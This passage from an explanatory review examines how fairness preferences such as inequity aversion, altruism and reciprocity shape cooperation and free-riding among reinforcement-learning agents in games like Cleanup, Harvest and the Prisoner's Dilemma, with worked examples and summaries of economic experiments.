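Suppose two agents share the work equally. One cleans for 50 steps while the other eats an apple every five steps, and then they swap. If smoothed rewards fade by 5 percent per step, the eater is about 3.4 apples ahead at the end of each shift. Over 100 steps each agent eats 10 apples, but each is ahead half the time. At beta = 0.05, each agent's guilt penalties add up to about 5 apples' worth. At beta = 0.1 they slightly exceed the 10 apples eaten, so both agents would score higher if neither ate. With 10-step shifts and beta = 0.05, the penalty would be only about 13 percent of the harvest, but the agents would spend more of their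 time walking between the river and the apples.

This may be why strongly guilty groups that saw true rewards stopped eating in the experiments by Mohamed and colleagues. The look-ahead that made inequity aversion work when agents could see the whole map relies on each agent's value function, a learned prediction of future reward based on what the agent currently sees. An agent estimates what another agent is about to earn by applying its own value function to what the other agent sees.

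This stopped working when each agent saw only the 15 by 15 cells around it. Mohamed and colleagues retuned every type of learner for the restricted view and trained it for 7 million steps instead of 5 million. The table shows how many apples groups collected in Cleanup when the agents had no memory.

| Preference | Others' rewards | Look-ahead | Apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | Estimated | Yes | 0 |
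| Inequity aversion | Estimated | No | 111 |
| Inequity aversion | True | Yes | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | True | No | 573 |
| Altruism | Estimated, in the learning update | No | about 1,280 |
| Altruism | True | No | about 1,900 |

The reward estimates still correlated with the true rewards at 0.98 to 0.99, as high as with the full view. The look-ahead failed because the value function had learned to evaluate the part of the map that its own agent saw, and another agent's window showed a different part. Any error in its estimates could make an agent appear to be ahead when it wasn't, and an agent averse to being ahead would then hold back from eating for no reason.

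The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The groups that collected 573 and 111 apples used different settings, the first chosen for agents without a look-ahead and the second for agents with one. Mohamed and colleagues also tuned these learners on only two training runs. But adding the look-ahead reduced the harvest to zero with both true and estimated rewards, so the diagnosis seems sound. Giving the agents memory partly solved the problem, raising the harvest from zero to about 400.

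The altruists in the fifth row also applied their value functions to other agents' windows, yet they collected about as many apples as with the full view. They used the resulting estimates to adjust how strongly they reinforced each action, so errors made their learning noisier but did not create a false gap in their reward. In Commons Harvest, altruists of this type collected 646 apples with the restricted view, while inequity-averse agents with a look-ahead did no better than selfish ones, which collected 187.

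### Agents that earn different amounts for the same behavior

Agents may also differ permanently in what they can earn, as in the versions of two games that Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) built in *Fairness over Equality*.

Coins is a game for two agents, each with its own color. An agent gets 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2. Cooperating therefore means collecting only coins of one's own color. In one asymmetric version, a low-reward agent gets 0.5 per coin and a high-reward agent gets 1.5. An agent still loses twice its own per-coin reward when the other takes its coin, so the low-reward agent loses 1 and the high-reward agent loses 3. In another version, rewards are equal, but when one of the agents takes the other's coin, only coins of the taker's color appear for the next 25 steps.

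The other game is Harvest with ten agents, where the beam removes its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it. In one version, five agents get 0.5 per apple and the other five get 1.5. In another, all apples are worth 1, but five agents have a wider beam. Demir and colleagues checked that defecting gave every type of agent a higher payoff than cooperating in all four versions.

Equalizing rewards lowers the collective return when agents value apples differently. Suppose a Harvest group has 300 apples, five low-reward agents who get 0.5 per apple, and five high-reward agents who get 1.5. If every agent eats 30 apples, the collective return is 300. For all ten to earn the same, the low-reward agents have to eat 225 of the apples, and the collective return falls to 225. If the high-reward agents ate all the apples, it would be 450.

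In the experiment, inequity aversion did worse than "equalize rewards". The low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the low-reward agents' large envy penalty for being behind. At their setting of alpha = 3, a low-reward agent that eats as often as everyone else incurs envy penalties about 30 times as large as the reward from its apples. Eating would still have been worthwhile, since each apple narrows the gap. The agents probably failed to learn this because the penalty was so large and depended mostly on what others were doing.

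Agents aiming for equal shares, the design that McKee and colleagues used with a 45-degree target, did better. But high-reward agents spent more time out of the game than low-reward ones, even though both types fired equally often. Demir and colleagues infer that the low-reward agents were targeting the high-reward ones, since removing a high earner narrows the payoff gap whether or not that agent has overharvested.

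In Coins, selfish agents collected every coin they could and ended with an average return of about zero, because half of the coins they took belonged to the other agent, who lost twice its own value for a coin each time. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but it worked less well on the high-reward agent, which gains more from stealing and incurs less guilt. When the high-reward agent takes the other's coin, it gains 1.5 and its partner loses 1, which opens a gap of 2.5. The low-reward agent gains only 0.5 by stealing but opens a gap of 3.5. At the settings used, the resulting guilt adds up to about 2.3 for the high-reward agent and 3.2 for the low-reward one.

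### Three corrections

Demir and colleagues changed both fairness preferences in three ways. They first rescale each agent's smoothed reward to its own range:

$$\text{rescaled reward}_i=\frac{s_i-\text{low}_i}{\text{high}_i-\text{low}_i}$$

Here s is agent i's current smoothed reward, and low and high are the lowest and highest values s has reached so far. Two agents that are each near their own maximum are then level, even if one earns three times as much as the other.

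They also multiply each agent's penalties by its own weight, so agents with more influence on the environment are held to a stricter standard. Finally, agents no longer need to know everyone's rewards. Each agent sees how well the agents within its view are doing. For the rest, it keeps its last estimate and updates it by copying the most recent estimate held by the agents it can see.

With these corrections, both agents in the unequal-reward version of Coins learned to collect only their own coins, and did so faster than with ordinary inequity aversion. In Harvest with unequal rewards, both types harvested and fired less. In Harvest with unequal beams, ordinary inequity aversion raised returns above those of selfish agents but widened the difference between the two types. The corrected version largely removed that difference. These results are learning curves over ten training runs, with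 no table of final returns, so the direction of the improvement is clearer than its size.

The tests are weak evidence about free-riders. Every agent in a group had the same kind of preference, so no fairness-minded agent had to deal with a selfish one. The tests also didn't include altruists, and they made three changes at once, so it is unclear which one mattered.

The weights are a particular concern because Demir and colleagues set them by hand, multiplying the penalties by 4 to 13.5 in Coins and by 4 or 6 in Harvest. Larger weights make sense once rewards are rescaled to between 0 and 1, but they also gave the corrected agents extra settings that the ordinary ones lacked. Influence doesn't fully explain the choices either, because in the version of Coins where one agent's thefts change which coins appear, that agent had a weight of 8 and its partner had 13.5.

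Rescaling can also hide exploitation, because an agent's range reflects what it has earned, not what it could have earned. Suppose a cleaner's smoothed reward has never been above 1 and is now 0.9, while a free-rider's has been as high as 10 and is now 5. On the corrected scale, the cleaner is at 0.9 and the free-rider is at 0.5, so the cleaner receives the guilt penalty.

Agents that can't see each other's rewards may avoid the problem of unequal scales by accident. Mohamed and colleagues tested Cleanup with two of the five agents valuing an apple at 2 instead of 1. Agents that estimate rewards value another agent's apple at what they would get from it themselves, so two agents that eat the same amount appear equal to each other. When the agents were inequity-averse, the poorest one earned 224 with estimated rewards and 117 with true rewards. But the agents that saw true rewards didn't respond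 to the difference in value either, because the two high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others whichever preference the group had. The experiment therefore can't show whether a stronger aversion to inequality would have made true rewards harmful.

### A free-rider who earns little

Comparing payoffs can also miss a free-rider. For example, Demir and colleagues describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. Payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers, with the first prisoner's listed first.

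| | Second prisoner cooperates | Second prisoner defects |
|---|---|---|
| First prisoner cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First prisoner defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

When the first prisoner cooperates and the second defects, the defector still serves 2 years more than the prisoner it exploited. An inequity-averse first prisoner is ahead in every outcome, so guilt, weighted by beta, is the only inequity term that matters for it. Defecting saves it one year but widens its lead by 3, so it cooperates whenever beta is at least 1/3, whatever the second prisoner does. The second prisoner is behind in every outcome, and defecting saves it a year and narrows the gap by 3, so it always defects. Together they serve 8 years instead of the 7 they would serve if both cooperated, and the first prisoner serves 3 instead of 1.

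Inequity aversion makes the first prisoner cooperate unconditionally. Without the extra five years, the same prisoner would defect against a defector. Rescaling restores this response, because a defector facing a cooperator is then at the top of its range and the cooperator is at the bottom of its own. Rescaling also makes the second prisoner feel guilty about defecting, but beta would now have to be at least 1 for guilt to prevent defection, because rescaling shrinks a difference of 3 years to 1.

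The same thing can happen in the running example if a free-rider keeps its unit and then loses it. The four contributors and the free-rider all earn 1.6, so nobody is behind or has a reason to withdraw or punish. The contributors keep contributing, and the collective return is 8 instead of 10. In Harvest, an agent that kills a patch by eating its last apple gains only that apple. If the agent has had little else to eat, an envious neighbor has no reason to fine it.

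### Judging the choice instead of the payoff

People respond to more than payoffs. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) found that responders in the ultimatum game rejected identical offers at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't produce this result. Under the formula, a responder offered 2 out of 10 scores 2 − 6 × alpha by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so they reject if alpha is above 1/3, whatever the proposer's alternatives were.

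Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, asked 111 students in Zurich how kind or unkind they would find various splits of 10 Swiss francs, on a scale from −100 to 100. The table shows the average rating of the same split, 8 francs for the proposer and 2 for the student.

| What the proposer could choose | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Any split | −71.9 |
| This split or its reverse (2 for the proposer, 8 for the student) | −47.7 |
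| Only this split | −31.5 |
| This split or less generous ones | −9.1 |

The payoff gap is 6 francs in every row. The students judged the split harshly when the proposer could easily have been fairer, and hardly minded it when the proposer had done their best. But they still disliked it somewhat when the proposer had no choice. These ratings were hypothetical. Falk and Fischbacher also describe an experiment with real decisions, in which people responded less strongly to moves made by a random device, though some still punished unfair moves even when a random device had made them. They mention other researchers who doubt that intentions matter much.

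Their theory combines intentions and outcomes. One player judges another's kindness by multiplying the difference between their payoffs by an intention factor between 0 and 1:

$$\text{kindness}_j=\vartheta_j\,(r_i-r_j)$$

The factor is 1 when the other player could have chosen a fairer outcome and lower when it couldn't. This would protect the lucky neighbor, who has already contributed everything and could not be kinder. But the sign of kindness still depends on who earns more. The prisoner with the previous conviction would count as kind even when it defects, because the other prisoner still serves less time. To recognize the defector as a free-rider, an agent would have to ignore relative payoffs and compare its own payoff with what it would have received had the other player chosen differently. Here, the defection adds two years to the agent's sentence.

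### Why an agent might rely on payoffs anyway

Judging choices requires information that agents often lack. In Harvest, picking an apple is harmless in a dense patch but a defection in a sparse one, so an agent would need to know the state of the patch as well as who picked the apple. In Cleanup, an agent at the river may be cleaning or doing nothing, so others can't tell from its location alone whether it is contributing. Researchers can label these behaviors because they designed the games, but a learning agent would have to work out the labels for itself.

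Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, note that a partner's actions are often partly hidden and their effects hard to predict. They argue that in a large class of games, an agent can still cooperate with cooperators and avoid exploitation by defectors by looking only at its own past rewards.

An agent's own reward is a different signal from the gap between its reward and someone else's. In the running example, a contributor that earns 2 can infer that everyone contributed, and one that earns 1.6 can infer that one player didn't. This signal is unaffected by a neighbor's windfall, and it still detects a free-rider who then loses its unit. However, the agent's own luck distorts it, and it doesn't identify the free-rider, so it is of little use for deciding whom to punish. Peysakhovich and Lerer also find limits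 to judging by consequences alone and discuss the need to understand intentions.

Payoffs aren't always easier to observe than contributions, either. Mohamed and colleagues built their estimating agents because one agent can rarely see another's reward outside a simulation. Demir and colleagues' local version still requires agents to share how well they are doing when they meet, and a free-rider would have reason to understate it.

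An altruist with a fixed weight avoids this judgment. With w = 0.5, all five players keep contributing after one of them receives a windfall, and the collective return is 11. In the prisoners' game, an altruist cooperates if w is at least 1/2, with or without the extra five years, because those years add the same amount to the outcome of either choice. However, an altruist also treats a real free-rider the same as a lucky or able contributor.

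It also needs rewards measured in comparable units. In Harvest with unequal rewards, a low-reward altruist with w above 1/3 would leave an apple for a high-reward agent, which gets three times as much from it. That raises the collective return if the scale reflects a real difference in benefit. If the scale only reflects how a designer chose to count apples, the altruist gives up the apple without any real gain to the group.

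## Altruism that depends on how others behave

An agent that puts a fixed weight on others' reward keeps helping free-riders, while inequity aversion makes it stop helping everyone, including contributors. An agent might avoid both problems by weighting each person's reward separately, so that it valued a contributor's reward and ignored or resented a free-rider's. Economists have modeled this idea in several ways, which differ in whether the weight depends on a person's character, conduct or earnings.

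### A weight that rises with the other person's altruism

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, gives each player a number *a* between −1 and 1. It is positive for an altruist, zero for a selfish player and negative for a spiteful one. Player i maximizes

$$U_i=r_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{a_i+\lambda a_j}{1+\lambda}\,r_j$$

λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, controls how much the other person's altruism matters. At λ = 0, the rule is unconditional altruism with w = *a*. This λ is unrelated to the one that smooths rewards in Cleanup and Harvest.

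At λ = 0.45, the value Levine settled on, an altruist with *a* = 0.5 puts a weight of 0.5/1.45, or 0.34, on a selfish partner and 0.5 on someone as altruistic as itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the selfish partner defects. An altruist cooperates with a defector if its weight on the defector is at least 1/4, so this one cooperates and earns 0 while the partner earns 5. Raising λ to its maximum of 1 lowers the weight only to 0.25, which makes the altruist indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

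Making the agent more altruistic doesn't solve the problem. To cooperate with a cooperator of its own type, the agent needs *a* of at least 2/3. It then places a weight of at least 1/3 on a selfish player, even at λ = 1, so it cooperates with selfish defectors too.

The rule is somewhat firmer in the public goods game. The table shows what an altruist with *a* = 0.5 gains, by its own score, from contributing its whole endowment in the running example. The other players are either selfish or altruists like itself, and everyone knows each player's type.

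| Selfish players among the other four | Fixed weight (λ = 0) | λ = 0.45 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

At λ = 0.45, the altruist stops contributing only when all four others are selfish. At λ = 1, it stops when at least three are selfish, which is also when contributors start earning less than 1, the payoff from mutual defection.

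An advantage of this rule over inequity aversion is that the weight depends on a player's type. The other altruists keep giving the same weight to an altruist that stops contributing, so contributions don't unravel one player at a time. A neighbor's windfall doesn't change the weight either.

But Levine's altruists never fine a selfish player, because their weight on that player's payoff stays positive. Only spiteful players do. Levine estimates that 28 percent of people have *a* = 0.29, 52 percent have −0.22 and 20 percent have −0.9. Someone at −0.22 would fine a selfish player if removing a unit of payoff cost less than 0.15, and an altruist if it cost less than 0.06. For someone at −0.9, the limits are 0.62 and 0.53, so the most willing punishers hardly distinguish between free-riders and contributors.

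### Why a fixed weight fails in bargaining

Levine made the weight conditional because of results from a 10-dollar ultimatum game that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries. In the last round, a middle group of about half the proposers asked for roughly 6 dollars, and a fifth asked for around 7 or more. Responders accepted the larger demands 65 percent of the time. For Levine's three types to produce that rate, people in the middle group must be indifferent between rejecting a 7-dollar demand and accepting the remaining 3 dollars.

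With a fixed weight w, a responder is indifferent between accepting and rejecting a demand of 7 dollars only if 3 + 7w = 0, or w = −0.43. But a proposer with that weight would score higher by demanding 7 dollars (3.71) than 6 (3.43), and the middle group demanded 6. A conditional weight removes the contradiction because it can change with what the responder learns about the proposer. A demand of 7 shows that the proposer is spiteful, so responders with *a* = −0.22 put a weight of −0.43 on that proposer, although they are less hostile towards people in general.

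Levine then applied the same numbers to other games. In one, two players took turns either grabbing most of a growing pot or passing. Players lost an average of 1.5 cents per game relative to the best choice under Levine's preferences, and 14.5 cents relative to the best choice for a selfish player. In Isaac and Walker's public goods experiments, the estimates imply that the altruistic 28 percent contribute everything at m = 0.75 and nobody contributes at m = 0.3. Subjects gave 29 percent of their tokens in groups of four and 24 percent in groups of ten at the higher m, and 0 and 7 percent at the lower one. (The cut-offs Levine prints leave out a term for the other players' average spite and are about 0.1 too low, but correcting them doesn't change which of the three types contributes.)

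The model does worse on individual behavior. Most people who contributed gave only part of their endowment, whereas Levine's players give all or nothing. The model also implies that nobody gives up a dollar so that someone else gets a dollar, but people do this in experiments where one player decides whether to share. And it classifies 72 percent of people as spiteful. Levine acknowledges that a four-player experiment by John Van Huyck and colleagues, which let people act spitefully, found very little spite. Levine takes this as a sign that people retaliate against what others do as well as respond to what kind of person they seem to be.

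### Withdrawing concern from people who misbehave

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, make the weight depend on conduct. In their two-player rule, player B maximizes

$$U_B=(1-v)\,r_B+v\,r_A$$

where the weight v depends on whether B is ahead or behind and falls if A has misbehaved. They fitted the rule to 903 decisions. On average, v was 0.42 when B was ahead and 0.02 when B was behind, and misbehavior by A lowered either figure by 0.11.

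An agent with exactly these weights is a conditional cooperator in the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma. Against a cooperator it scores 3 by cooperating and 5 × 0.58, or 2.9, by defecting. Against a defector it scores 1 by defecting and less by cooperating. If the partner misbehaved earlier but is now cooperating, the agent's score for defecting rises to 3.4, so it defects. The scores of 3 and 2.9 are close, though, and many of the people whose choices these weights average would decide differently.

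The evidence that people withdraw altruism comes from comparing the same choice after different histories of play. In one set of games, B chose between 400 for each player and 750 for A with 375 for B, so helping A cost B 25 and gave A 350.

| What A did first | Share of B players who helped, Barcelona | Share who helped, Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (A had no choice) | 48% | 50% |
| Passed up a large payoff that would have left B with nothing | 38% | 39% |
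| Passed up 550 for each player | 7% | 18% |

When players gave up an equal outcome of 550 each for a chance at 750, B players mostly stopped helping them. But B players didn't reward generosity, and helped slightly less often when their partner had given up money to let them choose than when their partner had done nothing.

Punishment was much rarer than withdrawal. In one game, A could pass up an equal split and let B choose between 800 for A with 200 for B and nothing for either. Only 6 of the 58 B players given this choice left both players with nothing. None of the 36 who faced the same choice without a prior move by A did so. The games were short and B players usually acted once, so the results don't show how they would treat a persistent free-rider.

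The rule doesn't define misbehavior, which is what an agent would most need from it. Charness and Rabin decided which of A's moves counted by asking whether the move put self-interest ahead of the total payoff and the worse-off player's payoff. A standard based on payoff differences fitted the data about equally well. They also sketch a version for larger groups, in which each player earns demerits between 0 and 1 for unfair choices. Players put less weight on the payoff of someone with more demerits, and at one setting of the model they will give up some of their own payoff to hurt that person. Each player's demerits depend on everyone's strategies and on the other players' demerits, and Charness and Rabin describe the model as too complicated to be mainly a tool for fitting data.

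### When more altruism lowers contributions

Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, show that adding altruism to an agent that punishes free-riders can lower contributions, even though the agent would then have two reasons to maintain the shared good.

In their model, each of n group members contributes an effort e between 0 and 1. Every unit of effort pays m to each member, and contributing e costs e²/2. Because small efforts are cheap, even a selfish member contributes e = m. Each member then sees what everyone gave and may take an amount s from anyone else at a cost of s²/2. Member i's weight on member j's reward is

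$$\frac{a+R\,(2e_j-1)}{n-1}$$

Here *a* is unconditional altruism, as in Levine's rule, and R is the strength of reciprocity. A member who gives nothing lowers the weight on its reward by R/(n − 1), one who gives everything raises it by the same amount, and one who gives half, which is the group's norm, leaves it unchanged.

The fines follow directly. Taking one more unit from j costs i the amount s, and it is worthwhile as long as i's weight on j is more negative than that. Each member therefore takes

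$$s=\frac{R\,(1-2e_j)-a}{n-1}$$

from j, or nothing if this is negative. The fine reaches zero when j contributes

$$e_0=\frac12-\frac{a}{2R}$$

Altruism lowers this threshold. With no altruism, a member must give half to avoid a fine. If *a* equals R, a member can give nothing without being fined.

Members anticipate the fines when they choose their effort. Each extra unit of effort below the threshold saves a member a total of 2R in fines from the n − 1 others, while extra effort above it saves nothing. For a range of altruism levels, this kink keeps everyone at the threshold, because giving less brings fines and giving more isn't worth the effort. Members there put zero weight on one another, because their altruism cancels their disapproval of a contribution below the norm. Within this range, more altruism lowers the threshold and therefore reduces contributions.

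With n = 5, m = 0.4 and R = 0.2, the model gives these results. Nobody receives a fine in any row.

| Altruism (*a*) | Each member contributes | Collective return |
|---|---|---|
| −0.12 | 0.80 | 6.4 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.4 |
| 0.04 | 0.40 | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 4.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 5.2 |
| 0.88 | 0.80 | 6.4 |

As altruism increases, contributions fall until *a* reaches 0.04, where members give no more than selfish players would. Contributions then rise, but they don't return to their level at *a* = 0 until *a* reaches 0.25. Because the model divides *a* among the four other members, *a* = 0.25 corresponds to w = 0.06, close to the 0.067 that Anderson and colleagues estimated for laboratory subjects. A slightly spiteful group, at *a* = −0.12, does as well as an extremely altruistic one, at *a* = 0.88.

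In the range where more altruism lowers contributions, it also lowers net benefits, because no fines are imposed there that altruism could prevent. Outside the range, more altruism raises both contributions and net benefits. The range is 4R² wide, or 0.16 here, so stronger reciprocity widens it. Hwang and Bowles prove a similar result for large groups that mix altruistic reciprocators with selfish members. Selfish members contribute partly out of fear of fines, so they also give less as the reciprocators become more altruistic. A larger share of reciprocators widens the harmful range.

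### How far the result carries

The harmful range ends at *a* = R(1 − 2m), so when m is 1/2 or more, it covers only spiteful groups, and adding altruism to any other group helps. With m that high, selfish members already give at least the norm. Many laboratory games, including the running example, have m below 1/2, but many real shared goods may not.

The result also depends on the assumption that members want to hurt low contributors for its own sake. If they punished to change behavior, a stronger concern for the group could make them punish more. Altruism would also do less damage if it made people angrier on behalf of those the free-rider had harmed. And if members rewarded high contributors instead of fining low ones, altruism could not reduce contributions. Hwang and Bowles raise all three possibilities.

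Some evidence about the motive for punishment comes from an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, in which 60 percent of cooperators punished defectors even when doing so could not narrow the payoff gap. In a 2010 experiment by Drew Fudenberg and Parag Pathak, players punished low contributors although no one learned about the fines until the game had ended, so a fine couldn't change anyone's behavior.

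Two further studies suggest that more altruistic people punish less. Among American students, Jeffrey Carpenter and colleagues (2009) found that people one standard deviation more altruistic spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment, a small effect. Simon Gächter and Benedikt Herrmann (2011) found that Russian adults who contributed more punished low contributors less, after controlling for how much less the target had contributed than they had. These findings support one step of the argument, but neither study showed that raising a group's altruism lowers contributions.

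The model gives each person both motives. Hwang and Bowles suggest, without working it out, that a group might do better if some members were altruists and others reciprocators, because altruism then couldn't make the punishers more lenient. But this can fail if too few members are left to punish. In the running example with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences, replacing too many punishers with altruists also removed the threat of fines.

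### Why conditional kindness can spread

A population's preferences may change as people copy those who do well, or as designers keep the agents that earn the most. Both processes put unconditional altruists at a disadvantage, because free-riders outearn them. In *Preference evolution and reciprocity*, Sethi and Somanathan (2001) studied reciprocal preferences, which put a positive weight on the payoffs of sufficiently altruistic people and a negative weight on those of selfish people. They prove that these preferences can invade a selfish population in a class of games where each player's payoff depends on its own action and the group's total. This holds whether players meet at random or tend to meet others of their own type.

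In a small example of such a game, two agents draw on a common resource. Each chooses an amount to take, and each unit is worth 100 × (1 − the total taken). Both know the other's preferences. An altruist puts a weight of 0.5 on everyone, while a reciprocator puts 0.5 on altruists and reciprocators and −0.5 on selfish agents.

| Pair | First agent takes | Second agent takes | First agent earns | Second agent earns |
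|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | 0.33 | 0.33 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Altruist and selfish | 0.20 | 0.40 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| Reciprocator and selfish | 0.43 | 0.29 | 12.2 | 8.2 |
| Reciprocator and reciprocator | 0.29 | 0.29 | 12.2 | 12.2 |

A lone altruist among selfish agents earns 8.0, while the selfish agents earn 11.1 from each other, so altruism dies out. A lone reciprocator among selfish agents earns 12.2 because it takes more than its partner would like, to hurt the partner, and the selfish partner then takes less because the resource is worth less. Reciprocators also restrain themselves with each other, so once they are common they earn 12.2, while a selfish newcomer earns 8.2.

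All of this requires agents to see each other's preferences. Suppose a lone reciprocator's preferences are hidden, and it expects its partner to be selfish. It takes 0.42, the partner still takes 0.33, and the reciprocator earns 10.4, less than the 11.1 it would have earned by being selfish. In general, if nobody can react to an agent's preferences, it earns the most by choosing its material best response, as a selfish agent does. An agent could still gain from kindness if it mostly met agents like itself.

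Fixed altruism can survive in some games. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* cites a 1998 result by Helmut Bester and Werner Güth, who found altruism stable in a simple two-player interaction where raising one's own action raises the other's payoff. The linear public goods game is less favorable to altruism because a selfish player contributes nothing, however altruistic its partner is.

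Reciprocators are not safe even after they have taken over. In the example, an altruist among them earns 12.2, the same as they do, so altruists could become common by chance and leave the population open to selfish newcomers. The problem is worse if reciprocators also give up some of their earnings to punish. Hwang and Bowles describe evolutionary models in which altruists benefit from the cooperation that reciprocators enforce but give up nothing to enforce it. The altruists replace the reciprocators and then lose out to free-riders.

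### Joining altruism and equality in a learning agent

Wei and colleagues built learning agents that use the function described earlier to combine altruism with a preference for equality. They posted the paper online in July 2026 but prepared it for a 2022 conference, so its learning methods are several years old. In two-agent Cleanup, their best setting weighted the agent's own return at 0.3 and its partner's at 0.7, with the equality parameter ρ at 0.2.

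These agents don't track what a partner does, but their generosity falls as the partner gets richer. Relative to an apple of its own, an agent values an extra apple for the partner at

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\left(\frac{R_{\text{own}}}{R_{\text{partner}}}\right)^{0.8}$$

This value is 2.3 if the two earn the same, about 1 if the partner earns three times as much, and 0.4 if it earns ten times as much. The agent's support for a free-rider therefore falls gradually as the free-rider pulls ahead. But the value never falls below zero, so the agent has no wish to fine anyone. Wei and colleagues list their agents' tendency not to punish free-riders as a limitation of the design.

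How well this protects an agent depends on where the payoff scale starts. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma, an agent with these settings scores 0.84 by cooperating with a defector and 1 by defecting, so it defects. It cooperates with a cooperator. If every payoff is 1 higher, the scores against a defector become 3.7 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so the same agent cooperates and is exploited. The agent is protected in the original game because cooperating with a defector would give it a payoff of 0.

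In their harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs. Groups of selfish agents, and groups in which each agent maximized the average of the two rewards (equivalent to w = 1), always ended with one cleaner and one free-rider. The groups that maximized the average earned 42 percent less than groups using the combined design. Neither comparison group used the 0.3 and 0.7 weights without the equality term. When Wei and colleagues held those weights fixed and strengthened the preference for equality, the agents split the apples and the cleaning more evenly but did about as much cleaning in total.

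In Harvest, most of the benefit came from altruism. With five agents, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference, and only an extreme value of −10 helped.

Every agent in these experiments had the same preferences as its partner. The results show that combining the two preferences can prevent free-riding from emerging between learners that both have them. They don't show how such an agent would act with a partner that was selfish from the start.

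### Agents that retaliate and then forgive

In their 2017 work on complex social dilemmas, Lerer and Peysakhovich instead made the agent's strategy firm against free-riders without changing how the agent values others. Their method trains two policies by self-play, a cooperative one that maximizes both players' total reward and a selfish one. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and, during play, estimates how much its partner has gained by not cooperating. Once that gain passes a limit, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then cooperates again.

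In the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma, a partner gains 2 by defecting once against a cooperating agent. Each round of mutual defection afterwards gives the partner 2 less than mutual cooperation would, so one round of retaliation cancels the gain and two make defection a loss. If the agent retaliates for two rounds and then cooperates again, a partner that always defects earns 5, 1 and 1 in each three-round cycle, an average of 2.33, compared with 3 from cooperating. The agent averages 0.67, below the 1 it would earn by always defecting, because it gives the partner another chance every third round. Longer retaliation reduces this shortfall.

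The agent's program retaliates whether or not doing so raises anyone's reward, so it avoids the credibility problem of a far-sighted altruist, which would prefer to end each strike while it is under way. A partner that knows which round is the last can still defect in that round without facing retaliation.

To judge each move, the agent has to see what its partner does and predict the consequences. The same two researchers' consequentialist agents, also from 2017, don't need to do either. They cooperate as long as their own average reward stays above a threshold, set between what they would expect to earn with a cooperative partner and with a defecting one. If the threshold is 1.5, halfway between 3 and 0, a partner can defect in almost half of the rounds and the agent will still cooperate. The agent then averages just over 1.5, and the partner averages just under 4, more than the 3 it would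 earn by always cooperating. With a stricter threshold of 2.7, the partner can defect in only 10 percent of rounds, but bad luck is more likely to make the agent stop cooperating.

Both kinds of agent were designed mainly for two players. In a larger group, switching to a selfish policy hurts everyone who is still contributing.

### Information and the cost of misjudging a partner

The table compares what each design needs to know and what it does if it mistakes a contributor for a free-rider.

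| Design | What the agent has to know | What it does to a misjudged contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Levine | How altruistic each partner is | Values its reward less, but often keeps contributing |
| Charness and Rabin | Both payoffs, and whether the partner passed up a fairer choice | Stops helping, and may pay to hurt it in the group version |
| Hwang and Bowles | Each member's contribution, and the group's norm | Fines it in proportion to the apparent shortfall |
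| Wei and colleagues | Both agents' total returns | Nothing, unless the partner is also richer |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich, judging actions | The partner's actions and what they gained it | Defects for a limited time |
| Peysakhovich and Lerer, judging returns | Its own rewards, and what cooperation should pay | Defects until its average recovers |

Character is the hardest of these to observe. A player that gives nothing may be selfish or may be a conditional cooperator that expected too little from the others to contribute, and Levine's rule treats the two very differently. Actions are easier to judge in a laboratory game than in Harvest.

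An agent can always observe its own reward, but it needs many rounds to detect a free-rider that way. In the running public goods game, one free-rider lowers each contributor's reward by 0.4 per round. If luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per round, the agent has to average about 24 rounds to keep the rates of false alarms and missed free-riders at 2.5 percent or less. By then a free-rider has gained 14.4 from not contributing, and each contributor has lost 9.6. An agent that could see the contributions would detect the free-rider after one round.

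Errors can also provoke repeated retaliation. If two tit-for-tat players misread each other's moves even 1 percent of the time, their payoffs average 2.25 per round instead of 3 over a long enough game. Similarly, two agents with Charness and Rabin's weights would never return to cooperation after one misjudgment on each side if neither ever cleared the other's record. Limited retaliation and proportional fines are two remedies. In Hwang and Bowles's example with no altruism, if the other four members misread a contribution of 0.5 as 0.3, they fine the contributor a total of 0.08, from a payoff of about 0.9.

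Whether an agent benefits from judging its partners depends on how common defectors are. Suppose an agent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 stops cooperating with anyone it judges to be a defector. It catches every defector, and any cooperator it wrongly accuses starts defecting in return. Compared with always cooperating, it gains 1 point per round from each defector and loses 2 for each cooperator it wrongly accuses. If a tenth of its partners are defectors, it benefits only if it wrongly accuses fewer than about 6 percent of cooperators. If half are defectors, it benefits even if it wrongly accuses almost half of the cooperators.

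Withdrawing cooperation is harder to justify when the goal is collective return. Withdrawing from a steady defector lowers the pair's total from 5 to 2, and withdrawing from a cooperator that responds in kind lowers it from 6 to 2. Withdrawal therefore raises the total only when it changes what the partner does later, or what other partners do because they expect it.
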